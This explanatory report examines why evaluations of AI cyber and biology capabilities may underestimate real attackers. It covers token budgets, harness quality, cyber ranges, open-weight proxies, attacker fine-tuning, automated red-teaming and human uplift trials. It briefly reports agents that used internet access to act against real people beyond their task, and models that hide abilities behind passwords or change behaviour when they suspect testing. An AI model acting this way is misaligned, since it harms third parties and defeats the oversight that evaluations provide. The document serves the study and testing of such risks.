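NEI asked the NRC in 2025 to stop running the exercises. The NRC's staff recommended that the agency run two exercises per inspection and let plants write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval. In April 2026 the commissioners went further toward NEI's position, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will run one exercise per inspection until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, it will only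 observe an exercise that the plant runs. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* presents the wider overhaul as a way to meet the same goals with about half the resources.

Federal law requires the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the exercises. The agency has relied on an independent mock adversary force, standardized laser equipment and scenarios written by its own inspectors. It uses none of these when it observes a plant's own exercise. The commissioners have told the staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's equipment and mock attackers, and to present a transition plan by June 2028. They also want the agency to tighten oversight promptly if performance declines. Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious" and compares it to a self-assessment plan the industry proposed before September 11.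 The head of the exercise program at the time dismissed that plan as approving "whatever the industry decided it could afford".

In June, the NRC followed with a broader proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which covers matters from drug testing to physical security. The NRC estimates that it would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years while maintaining adequate protection. Lyman objects that it would also narrow the definition of sabotage. By his account, a deliberate meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island would not count as sabotage if the projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits.

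AI developers who choose and pay for their own red teams have a similar conflict of interest. They could write down which attackers they consider plausible before estimating the cost of stopping them, then list the ones they have decided not to defend against.

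## How much do evaluations miss when their budget and methods are weaker than an attacker's?

An evaluator who caps a model's token budget also limits how strong the mock attacker can be. The cap keeps tests affordable and makes models easier to compare. The cap did little harm when most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. Recent models make better use of extra tokens, so an attacker who pays for a longer run may succeed where the evaluator's agent ran out of tokens. The attacker may also have a better harness, better prompts or a fine-tuned model. Researchers have measured the gaps in both budget and methods, mostly in hacking tests.

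### What a larger budget finds

AISI and the security firm Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tasks on models released through November 2025, with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds in which the model acts and sees the result. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool that condensed the earlier history of a long attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

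These late successes were cheap, with the average run at AISI's limit costing about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. A full evaluation costs far more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the harness, and had too few runs to measure success rates precisely.

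AISI's *More compute, more capability* then tested large budgets on several benchmarks, including public ones. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Scores on mathematical and academic questions rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. A hacking agent can run its attack and see whether it works, but a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback.

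Extra spending may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, rose with spending, though very unevenly, while spending more brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. If this holds more widely, an evaluation with a low spending cap underestimates a model's value to attackers more than its value to defenders.

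A token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by its 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

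The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon appeared to double every eight months with the smaller budget, it would appear to double every five months with the larger one.

AISI has a good reason to keep the smaller budget for some purposes: without the cap, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that their horizons can't be calculated. A low cap helps compare models over time, but an evaluator who wants an upper limit on what attackers can do needs a much higher cap.

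### Extending the line

AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If the success rate is s₀ at a budget of B₀, and each doubling adds k points, then at a budget of B

s(B) = s₀ + k log₂(B/B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Success rises 25 percentage points as the budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.64 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another tenfold increase, to 500 million tokens, is 3.32 doublings and would add about 18 points, bringing the success rate to about 48%. If costs rose in proportion, even the most expensive of these runs would cost less than $600, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

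The line can describe only the middle of the curve. It predicts no successes below about 1 million tokens and a success rate above 100% beyond about 410 billion. Success probably rises steadily because tasks differ in how many tokens they need, so each doubling of the budget lets the model solve more of them. The rise stops when the model can't solve the remaining tasks at any budget. If the model in AISI's illustration could only ever solve 40% of the tasks, its success rate would fall below the line by about 180 million tokens.

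However, AISI notes that results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, suggest that gains at high budgets may not continue for all software engineering tasks. AISI later found a 25% gain on software, but that finding covers budgets only up to 10 million tokens, so it doesn't show whether gains continue beyond that. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model made use of up to 1 billion tokens. Whether gains continue at high budgets probably depends on the kind of software task.

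An attacker can divide the tokens among many fresh attempts instead of using them all in one long run. In AISI's illustration, 50 million tokens would be enough for 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long run. But the 5% could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case fresh attempts would add nothing. An evaluator can tell which is closer to the truth by repeating each task.

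*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two ways of using tokens by testing four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measures performance in Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Ten times as many independent attempts should add exactly 400 points, because if one side has ten attempts, the other has one, and all eleven are equally likely to be the best, the first side has ten-to-one odds of winning.

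Every system kept improving as its budget grew, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank, eventually falling below 400 points. Beyond that point, starting again was a better use of tokens than continuing. The point came at different budgets for different systems and tasks, so evaluators can't rely on one rule for when to restart. If they give each task only a single long run, they may underestimate an attacker with the same budget who uses it better.

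### The cyber ranges

Most of these tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company involves many steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for the model to attack. They include The Last Ones, the corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system that takes seven.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% in relative terms, with no sign of a plateau, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's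 cyber capabilities*, an average of 16 in runs of up to 100 million. The choice of model mattered more than the budget, since GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven, averaged only 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens.

Counting steps can exaggerate a model's progress because the later steps take longer. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 6 hours. The whole attack was estimated at the time to take 14 hours, and AISI now puts it at 20.

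In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers. AISI therefore did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model then completed both ranges. The table gives the latest results for several models.

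| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, and AISI later reported three successes. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce a difference this large.

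Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. The Last Ones was weakly defended and had a deliberately planted way in, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

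GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and its 11 successes leave out any runs that did not finish. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. That rate applies only to this cyber range under these conditions. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

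The token budget was hardly an obstacle for the two Astra models, since almost any attacker could pay a few hundred dollars. Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Its results on The Last Ones show that it could carry out long attacks, but its score of zero on Zero Energy doesn't show whether it was close to a solution or had no workable approach.

### Better methods with the same model

Building a good harness takes more skill than buying tokens. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which evaluators' methods led them to underestimate models. On InterCode-CTF, a popular set of hacking puzzles, researchers first reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o. Another team reached 92% with the same model after working on elicitation for five weeks. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported 5% success at buffer overflows,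 a kind of memory attack, and 24% at a more advanced memory attack. Google's Project Naptime raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent.

These gains are much larger than those from extra tokens. At 5.4 points per doubling, going from 40% to 92% would take about 800 times the token budget. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ from AISI's, but it suggests that an evaluator with a poor harness can't easily make up for it by paying for longer runs.

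Petrov and Volkov, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tried asking outsiders to do the elicitation. In March 2025 they ran a 48-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which teams win points by breaking into systems or solving puzzles to find hidden strings of text. It had 20 challenges, a prize pool of $7,500 and 403 registered teams, most of them human. AI teams had to enter agents that worked without human help. The organizers set the difficulty so that one of their older agents, React&Plan, would solve about half of the challenges.

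React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best AI agent came 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams. But about 60% of those teams solved nothing, and the agent was in the top 13% of the rest.

Developers' effort made surprisingly little difference among the top agents. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours building the leading agent's harness. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools, mostly by adjusting the prompts, and also solved 19 challenges. Palisade's second agent, which was Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest, solved 19 too and finished one place behind CAI. The contest compared complete agents, so its results don't separate the effect of the harness from that of the underlying model.

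The simple agents did much worse in a second contest that month, Cyber Apocalypse. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished in the top 10% of about 8,000 teams, but Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only five. Its harness had not been designed to interact with outside machines, as about two thirds of the challenges required. The first contest could not have exposed this weakness, because the organizers had chosen puzzles that agents could solve on their own computers. An evaluator who had used only Palisade's agents in the second contest would have greatly underestimated how well AI could do at these challenges.

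Petrov and Volkov propose regular prize contests for elicitation as a cheap way to find capabilities that in-house teams have missed. Recruitment may limit how much these contests reveal. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, though the makers of CAI came forward on their own. They suspect that such companies already have customers or prove their abilities in other ways. A contest with modest prizes will also miss attackers who want to keep a good method secret. It can still raise the lower bound on what a model can do, and several teams are less likely than one to overlook a useful tool.

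### Hiding a capability on purpose

Gains like these show that an earlier method was inadequate, but not whether the new one has found everything. Researchers can test a method directly by hiding a known capability in a model, a form of positive control. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. It used the standard training method for some models and, for others, a new one based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen material. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

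The results depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions, carefully designed prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. When the hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

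An evaluator who could only send prompts would therefore have missed the hidden coding ability. A larger token budget would not necessarily have helped, because the problem was the type of access. Whether this error matters depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who has stolen the model's weights can fine-tune it, while one with an ordinary account may be limited to prompts, like the evaluator.

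The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to real models. An ability that researchers locked away may be easier or harder to recover than one that nobody has found. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. The result is dangerous either way if an attacker could do the same training. But an evaluator who wants to know what the model could already do should give the same training to a similar model without the hidden ability, for comparison.

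Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This suspicion may matter less than what the model thinks the test is for. In the safety tests in Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), telling an agent only that it was under evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the test's purpose changed its performance a great deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

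### Checking whether the budget was large enough

Evaluators can often see from their own results that they stopped too early. They can run every attempt with the largest budget available, then count how many would have succeeded under each smaller cap. *Beyond Success Rate* describes this kind of comparison as the most credible, because the model, tasks and runs are the same. If the last doubling of the budget still added successes, the final score is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

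A flat curve is less conclusive, especially after few runs. In AISI's illustration, each doubling turns about 5.4% of runs from failures into successes. With 20 independent runs, there is about a 33% chance that the last doubling adds no successes, so the curve looks flat when it is still rising. With 100 runs, that chance is about 0.4%.

The curve can also be flat at zero because the whole task is too long for the budget. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who recorded only complete takeovers and stopped at 10 million would have seen a flat line, even though the models were completing more steps as the budget grew. Scoring partial progress, as AISI does, makes this mistake less likely and could help interpret Sol's failure on Zero Energy.

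A larger budget cannot raise the score of a model that already solves every task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%. It scored 52% at evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%, so the benefit of a larger budget could still be tested on those tasks.

Irregular also suggests calculating the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the budget grows and more runs succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that fail anyway. AISI recommends finding the budget where it is lowest, to avoid both underestimating the model and overspending. But that budget may be far smaller than the one with the highest success rate. In AISI's illustration, if every run used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens with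 the 2-million cap and 167 million with the 50-million cap. A gang that will accept any victim may prefer the smaller budget, but a spy who wants one particular network will keep spending as long as the chance of success keeps rising. An evaluator worried about spies therefore needs to test budgets above the one with the lowest cost per success.

### What money can and cannot buy

Evaluators can close the token gap by spending more, and at the prices AISI reports they have little excuse not to. Unskilled attackers can exploit this gap most easily, since they only have to let the model run longer. Even evaluators who outspend today's attackers need to repeat the test as prices fall. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

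The gap in methods is harder to close because evaluators may not know what their harness lacks. An off-the-shelf agent is sometimes enough, as in Palisade's first contest, but it can also lack something essential, as in the second. Prizes can attract people with better ideas, but the evaluator can't tell in advance how much they will find. Fine-tuning also takes skill, and it requires the developer's permission or a copy of the weights.

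Safety rules create a further gap between evaluators and attackers. AISI used to give its test agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026, AISI reported that some agents had used this access to act against real people, beyond the limits of their task, and it paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it had introduced by October. Most of the testing could then resume, but under restrictions that a criminal would have no reason to adopt.

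## Can a weaker or older AI model stand in for a stronger one?

Evaluators often test a different model from the one an attacker will use, even when they have a generous budget and a good harness. A developer may rely on its previous model's results when it releases a successor. Researchers who cannot get a closed model's weights may study an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Testers may use a helpful-only model in place of the version customers get, and automated red teams may use a weak model to attack a stronger one. Older models, open-weight models and weak attacking models usually lead evaluators to underestimate the danger, while helpful-only models usually lead them to overestimate it.

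### An earlier model for its successor

A newer model can probably carry out any attack its predecessor can, and it may also succeed where the predecessor failed, as Astra did against a browser eight weeks after Sol's release. To allow for this, a developer can require a margin between the older model's capabilities and the level the developer considers dangerous. How long the margin lasts depends on how fast models improve.

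In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. If the dangerous time horizon is *m* times the older model's, and horizons double every *D* months, the margin lasts for

t = D log₂ m

For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 80% of hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If a developer considers a model dangerous once that task length reaches 128 minutes, the margin is three doublings, which would last 24 months at the November rate and 14 months at the February rate.

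Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, so there is no third doubling time to put into the formula. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. If time horizons jumped similarly, every margin would run out about seven months earlier.

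| Margin | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Every 4.7 months, with a seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.7 months | Gone when the new model appears |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 8 times | 24 months | 14.1 months | 7.1 months |
| 16 times | 32 months | 18.8 months | 11.8 months |

Sonnet 4.5's margin would have lasted about ten months. By July 2026, AISI estimated the best models' horizon at about 2 hours with the same token cap. Sonnet 4.5 had not been the strongest model at hacking, so part of the margin may already have been gone when it came out. A developer who measures the margin from its own last model can also overestimate it if a competitor is ahead.

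These doubling times are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot tell from these tasks how long a task must be before the model fails. The February estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model is left out. METR's results imply 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months since 2024 from another research firm, Lyptus Research. At these recent rates, an eightfold margin would last between 12 and 17 months, and larger token budgets would shorten it.

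A model can also improve while keeping the same name, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two rounds of testing. SecureBio's tests of early versions of GPT-5.5 may therefore have understated the final model's capabilities.

### An open-weight model for a closed one

Outside researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model and examine its internal activity, which they usually cannot do with a closed one. But the best open-weight models are less capable, so their failures are weak evidence that the best closed models would fail too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured the difference in July, using a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

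Kimi K3 was a better guide to whether a model could complete the cyber range The Last Ones. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, which was enough to show that such an attack was possible. But its success rate understated the reliability of the best closed models, which succeeded in six or seven.

Evaluators could try to correct for the difference by estimating how many months open-weight models lag behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released 4 months earlier, but on simulated networks it matched only those released almost 7 months earlier. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed model's horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as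 long as the best open-weight model's.

The latest figures are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) made its estimate in October using GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new ranges, it performed about as well as a closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

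Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.
- Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged over the leading open-weight models since January.
- CAISI found a lag of about 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April.

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag closed models by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, possibly because public questions end up in training data. An evaluator who uses an open-weight model to represent a closed one should assume the longer lag, to avoid underestimating the closed model. A company preparing for criminals to get today's best capabilities should assume the shorter lag.

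AISI's comparison probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because AISI did no special elicitation. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help only if some of them got past the step where the model usually stalls.

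An open-weight model's success is direct evidence of what attackers can do, because they can download the same model. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Fine-tuning a model as an attacker would

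A developer planning to publish a model's weights has to consider what attackers could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss. The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

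The testers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired answers. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to solve biology problems with a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles with a browser and a terminal. This training is an attempt at a bounding adversary, since few attackers could match OpenAI's methods. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

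OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High, the danger level under Critical. A version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below High too. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals that attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 overall and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss.

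The hacking version's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. The model never refused these tasks in the first place, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

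None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints, so that test cannot show that gpt-oss is weaker than o3. The evidence for that comes from the puzzles.

The study's other weaknesses bias its results in different directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which made gpt-oss look like a larger advance over them than it was. But the training data were limited and the tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. The testers also did not restore the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's original training. This may not matter much, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the same filtering.

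Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. They warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models, because small increases compound. Ten releases that each raised a measure of capability by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6.

### A helpful-only model for a safeguarded one

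Refusals can hide a model's capabilities. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Removing a model's refusals deliberately gives testers an advantage. They cannot try every jailbreak that someone might discover after release, but if the model fails even without refusals, a new jailbreak is unlikely to make it succeed. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 in the biology tests as an "upper-bound proxy" for what attackers could achieve by jailbreaking the model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. In the hacking tests they used the ordinary version, because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

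The same advantage exaggerates what an ordinary customer could do. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards in their July tests, so the 20 successes in 41 tasks measure the models' capabilities, not what customers could do with the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A much less capable model can therefore be more useful to a criminal. If a closed model's safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, and those who get through succeed half the time, an attacker's overall chance of success is 5%. An open-weight model without safeguards that succeeds 10% of the time would be the better choice.

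A test with a helpful-only model can't produce the nine-in-ten figure. It also doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a jailbreak, whether the developer's monitoring would detect the attacker, or whether a ban would come soon enough to matter. Nor does it cover someone who steals the weights and trains the model further. In OpenAI's biology experiment, the improvement came partly from greater ability and partly from the model no longer refusing, so testing a model that had only stopped refusing would have understated what such a thief could achieve.

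### A weak attacking model against a stronger target

Developers increasingly use AI models to search for ways past other models' safeguards. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. More capable models were better attackers and, in most cases, harder targets. The attackers' success rate fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

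Let *a* and *t* be the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and *p* the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once in up to 25 tries. Panfilov and colleagues' typical curve is

logit(p) = 1.73 [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). An attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest one in the study, would succeed on 31% of requests against a target that also scores 62%. It would succeed on 9% against a target that scores 80%, and on 2% against one that scores 90%.

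A developer who used this attacker on three successive models would see the success rate fall from 31% to 2% and might conclude that its safeguards had improved. But according to the same curve, an attacker that scored 90% would succeed against the newest model 31% of the time. The 2% is a fair estimate only if real attackers have nothing better than the developer's attacking model. For the same reason, Panfilov and colleagues expect human red teams to find less as models overtake them.

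Attackers' models also improve after the test. About five months after Claude Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download with roughly the same hacking ability. If general capability follows a similar path, a closed model still in use after five months may face freely available attacker models about as capable as itself. In the example above, improving from 62% to 80% would raise an attacker's success rate against the same 80% target from 9% to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model appears.

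A positive control can mislead the evaluator if it is an older model with known weaknesses. The attacker may do well because the older model is an easier target, and the evaluator will then overestimate the attacker's chance of finding similar weaknesses in the new model. The control should be about as capable as the model under test.

A low success rate can also reflect good safeguards. Four early Llama models resisted much more capable attackers, probably because of their safety training, although the Llama 2 models among them also refused some harmless requests. To help distinguish good safeguards from a weak attacker, evaluators can use several attackers of increasing capability. If success rises steeply with the attacker's capability, they should not expect the low rate to last.

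The exam score is only a rough measure of attacking ability. It predicted success well across the study, but a weaker model with specialized training might attack better than other models with the same score, and people can apply what they learn in one attempt to the next. Real attackers can also combine several models, which may do more together than any of them could alone.

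## Do trials with volunteers show how much real attackers would gain?

An AI model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but in biology a person usually has to do the laboratory work. Evaluators therefore measure uplift in biology with trials in which some volunteers have a model and others have only the internet. The volunteers stand in for would-be terrorists but differ from them in ways that could raise or lower the measured uplift.

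### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and firewalls blocked every known AI tool.

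Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as patience. The control group shows what the volunteers could have done without the models. If the group with the models does much better, the models are probably the reason.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so Hong and colleagues set five proxy tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave the volunteers goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Two couriers shuffled the groups' samples before passing them on, so the staff who scored a sample didn't know which group had produced it. But the volunteers knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

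*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. This shows whether the person added anything or just passed on the model's answer, though it works only for tasks that a computer can do.

If a share *p₀* of the control group succeeds and a share *p₁* of the group with the model succeeds, the absolute uplift is *p₁* − *p₀* and the relative uplift is *p₁*/*p₀*. A rise from 5% to 15% is an absolute uplift of 10 percentage points and a threefold relative uplift. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also threefold, but it adds only one success for every 500 people who try.

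*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* prefers the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scores. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. In a small trial, a control group can easily have no successes by chance. If 5% of novices could succeed unaided, a control group of 20 would have no successes 36% of the time. One success in the group using the model would then trigger the warning.

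Keeping the groups separate is difficult. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees worried that models would change during a study and that control groups would use AI without permission. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, notes that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can use commercial models after hours. If a tenth of a control group secretly used the model as much as the treatment group did, a true uplift of 10 points would appear as 9. In the Cambridge trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

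### Why a stronger volunteer does not bound the gain

The dominance argument puts an upper bound on a weaker attacker's chance of success, but it doesn't bound uplift. Uplift is the difference between the chances of success with and without the model, and both are higher for a stronger stand-in. The table gives invented figures for three groups.

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
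|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| Trained scientists | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 2.0 |
| Specialists | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 1.1 |

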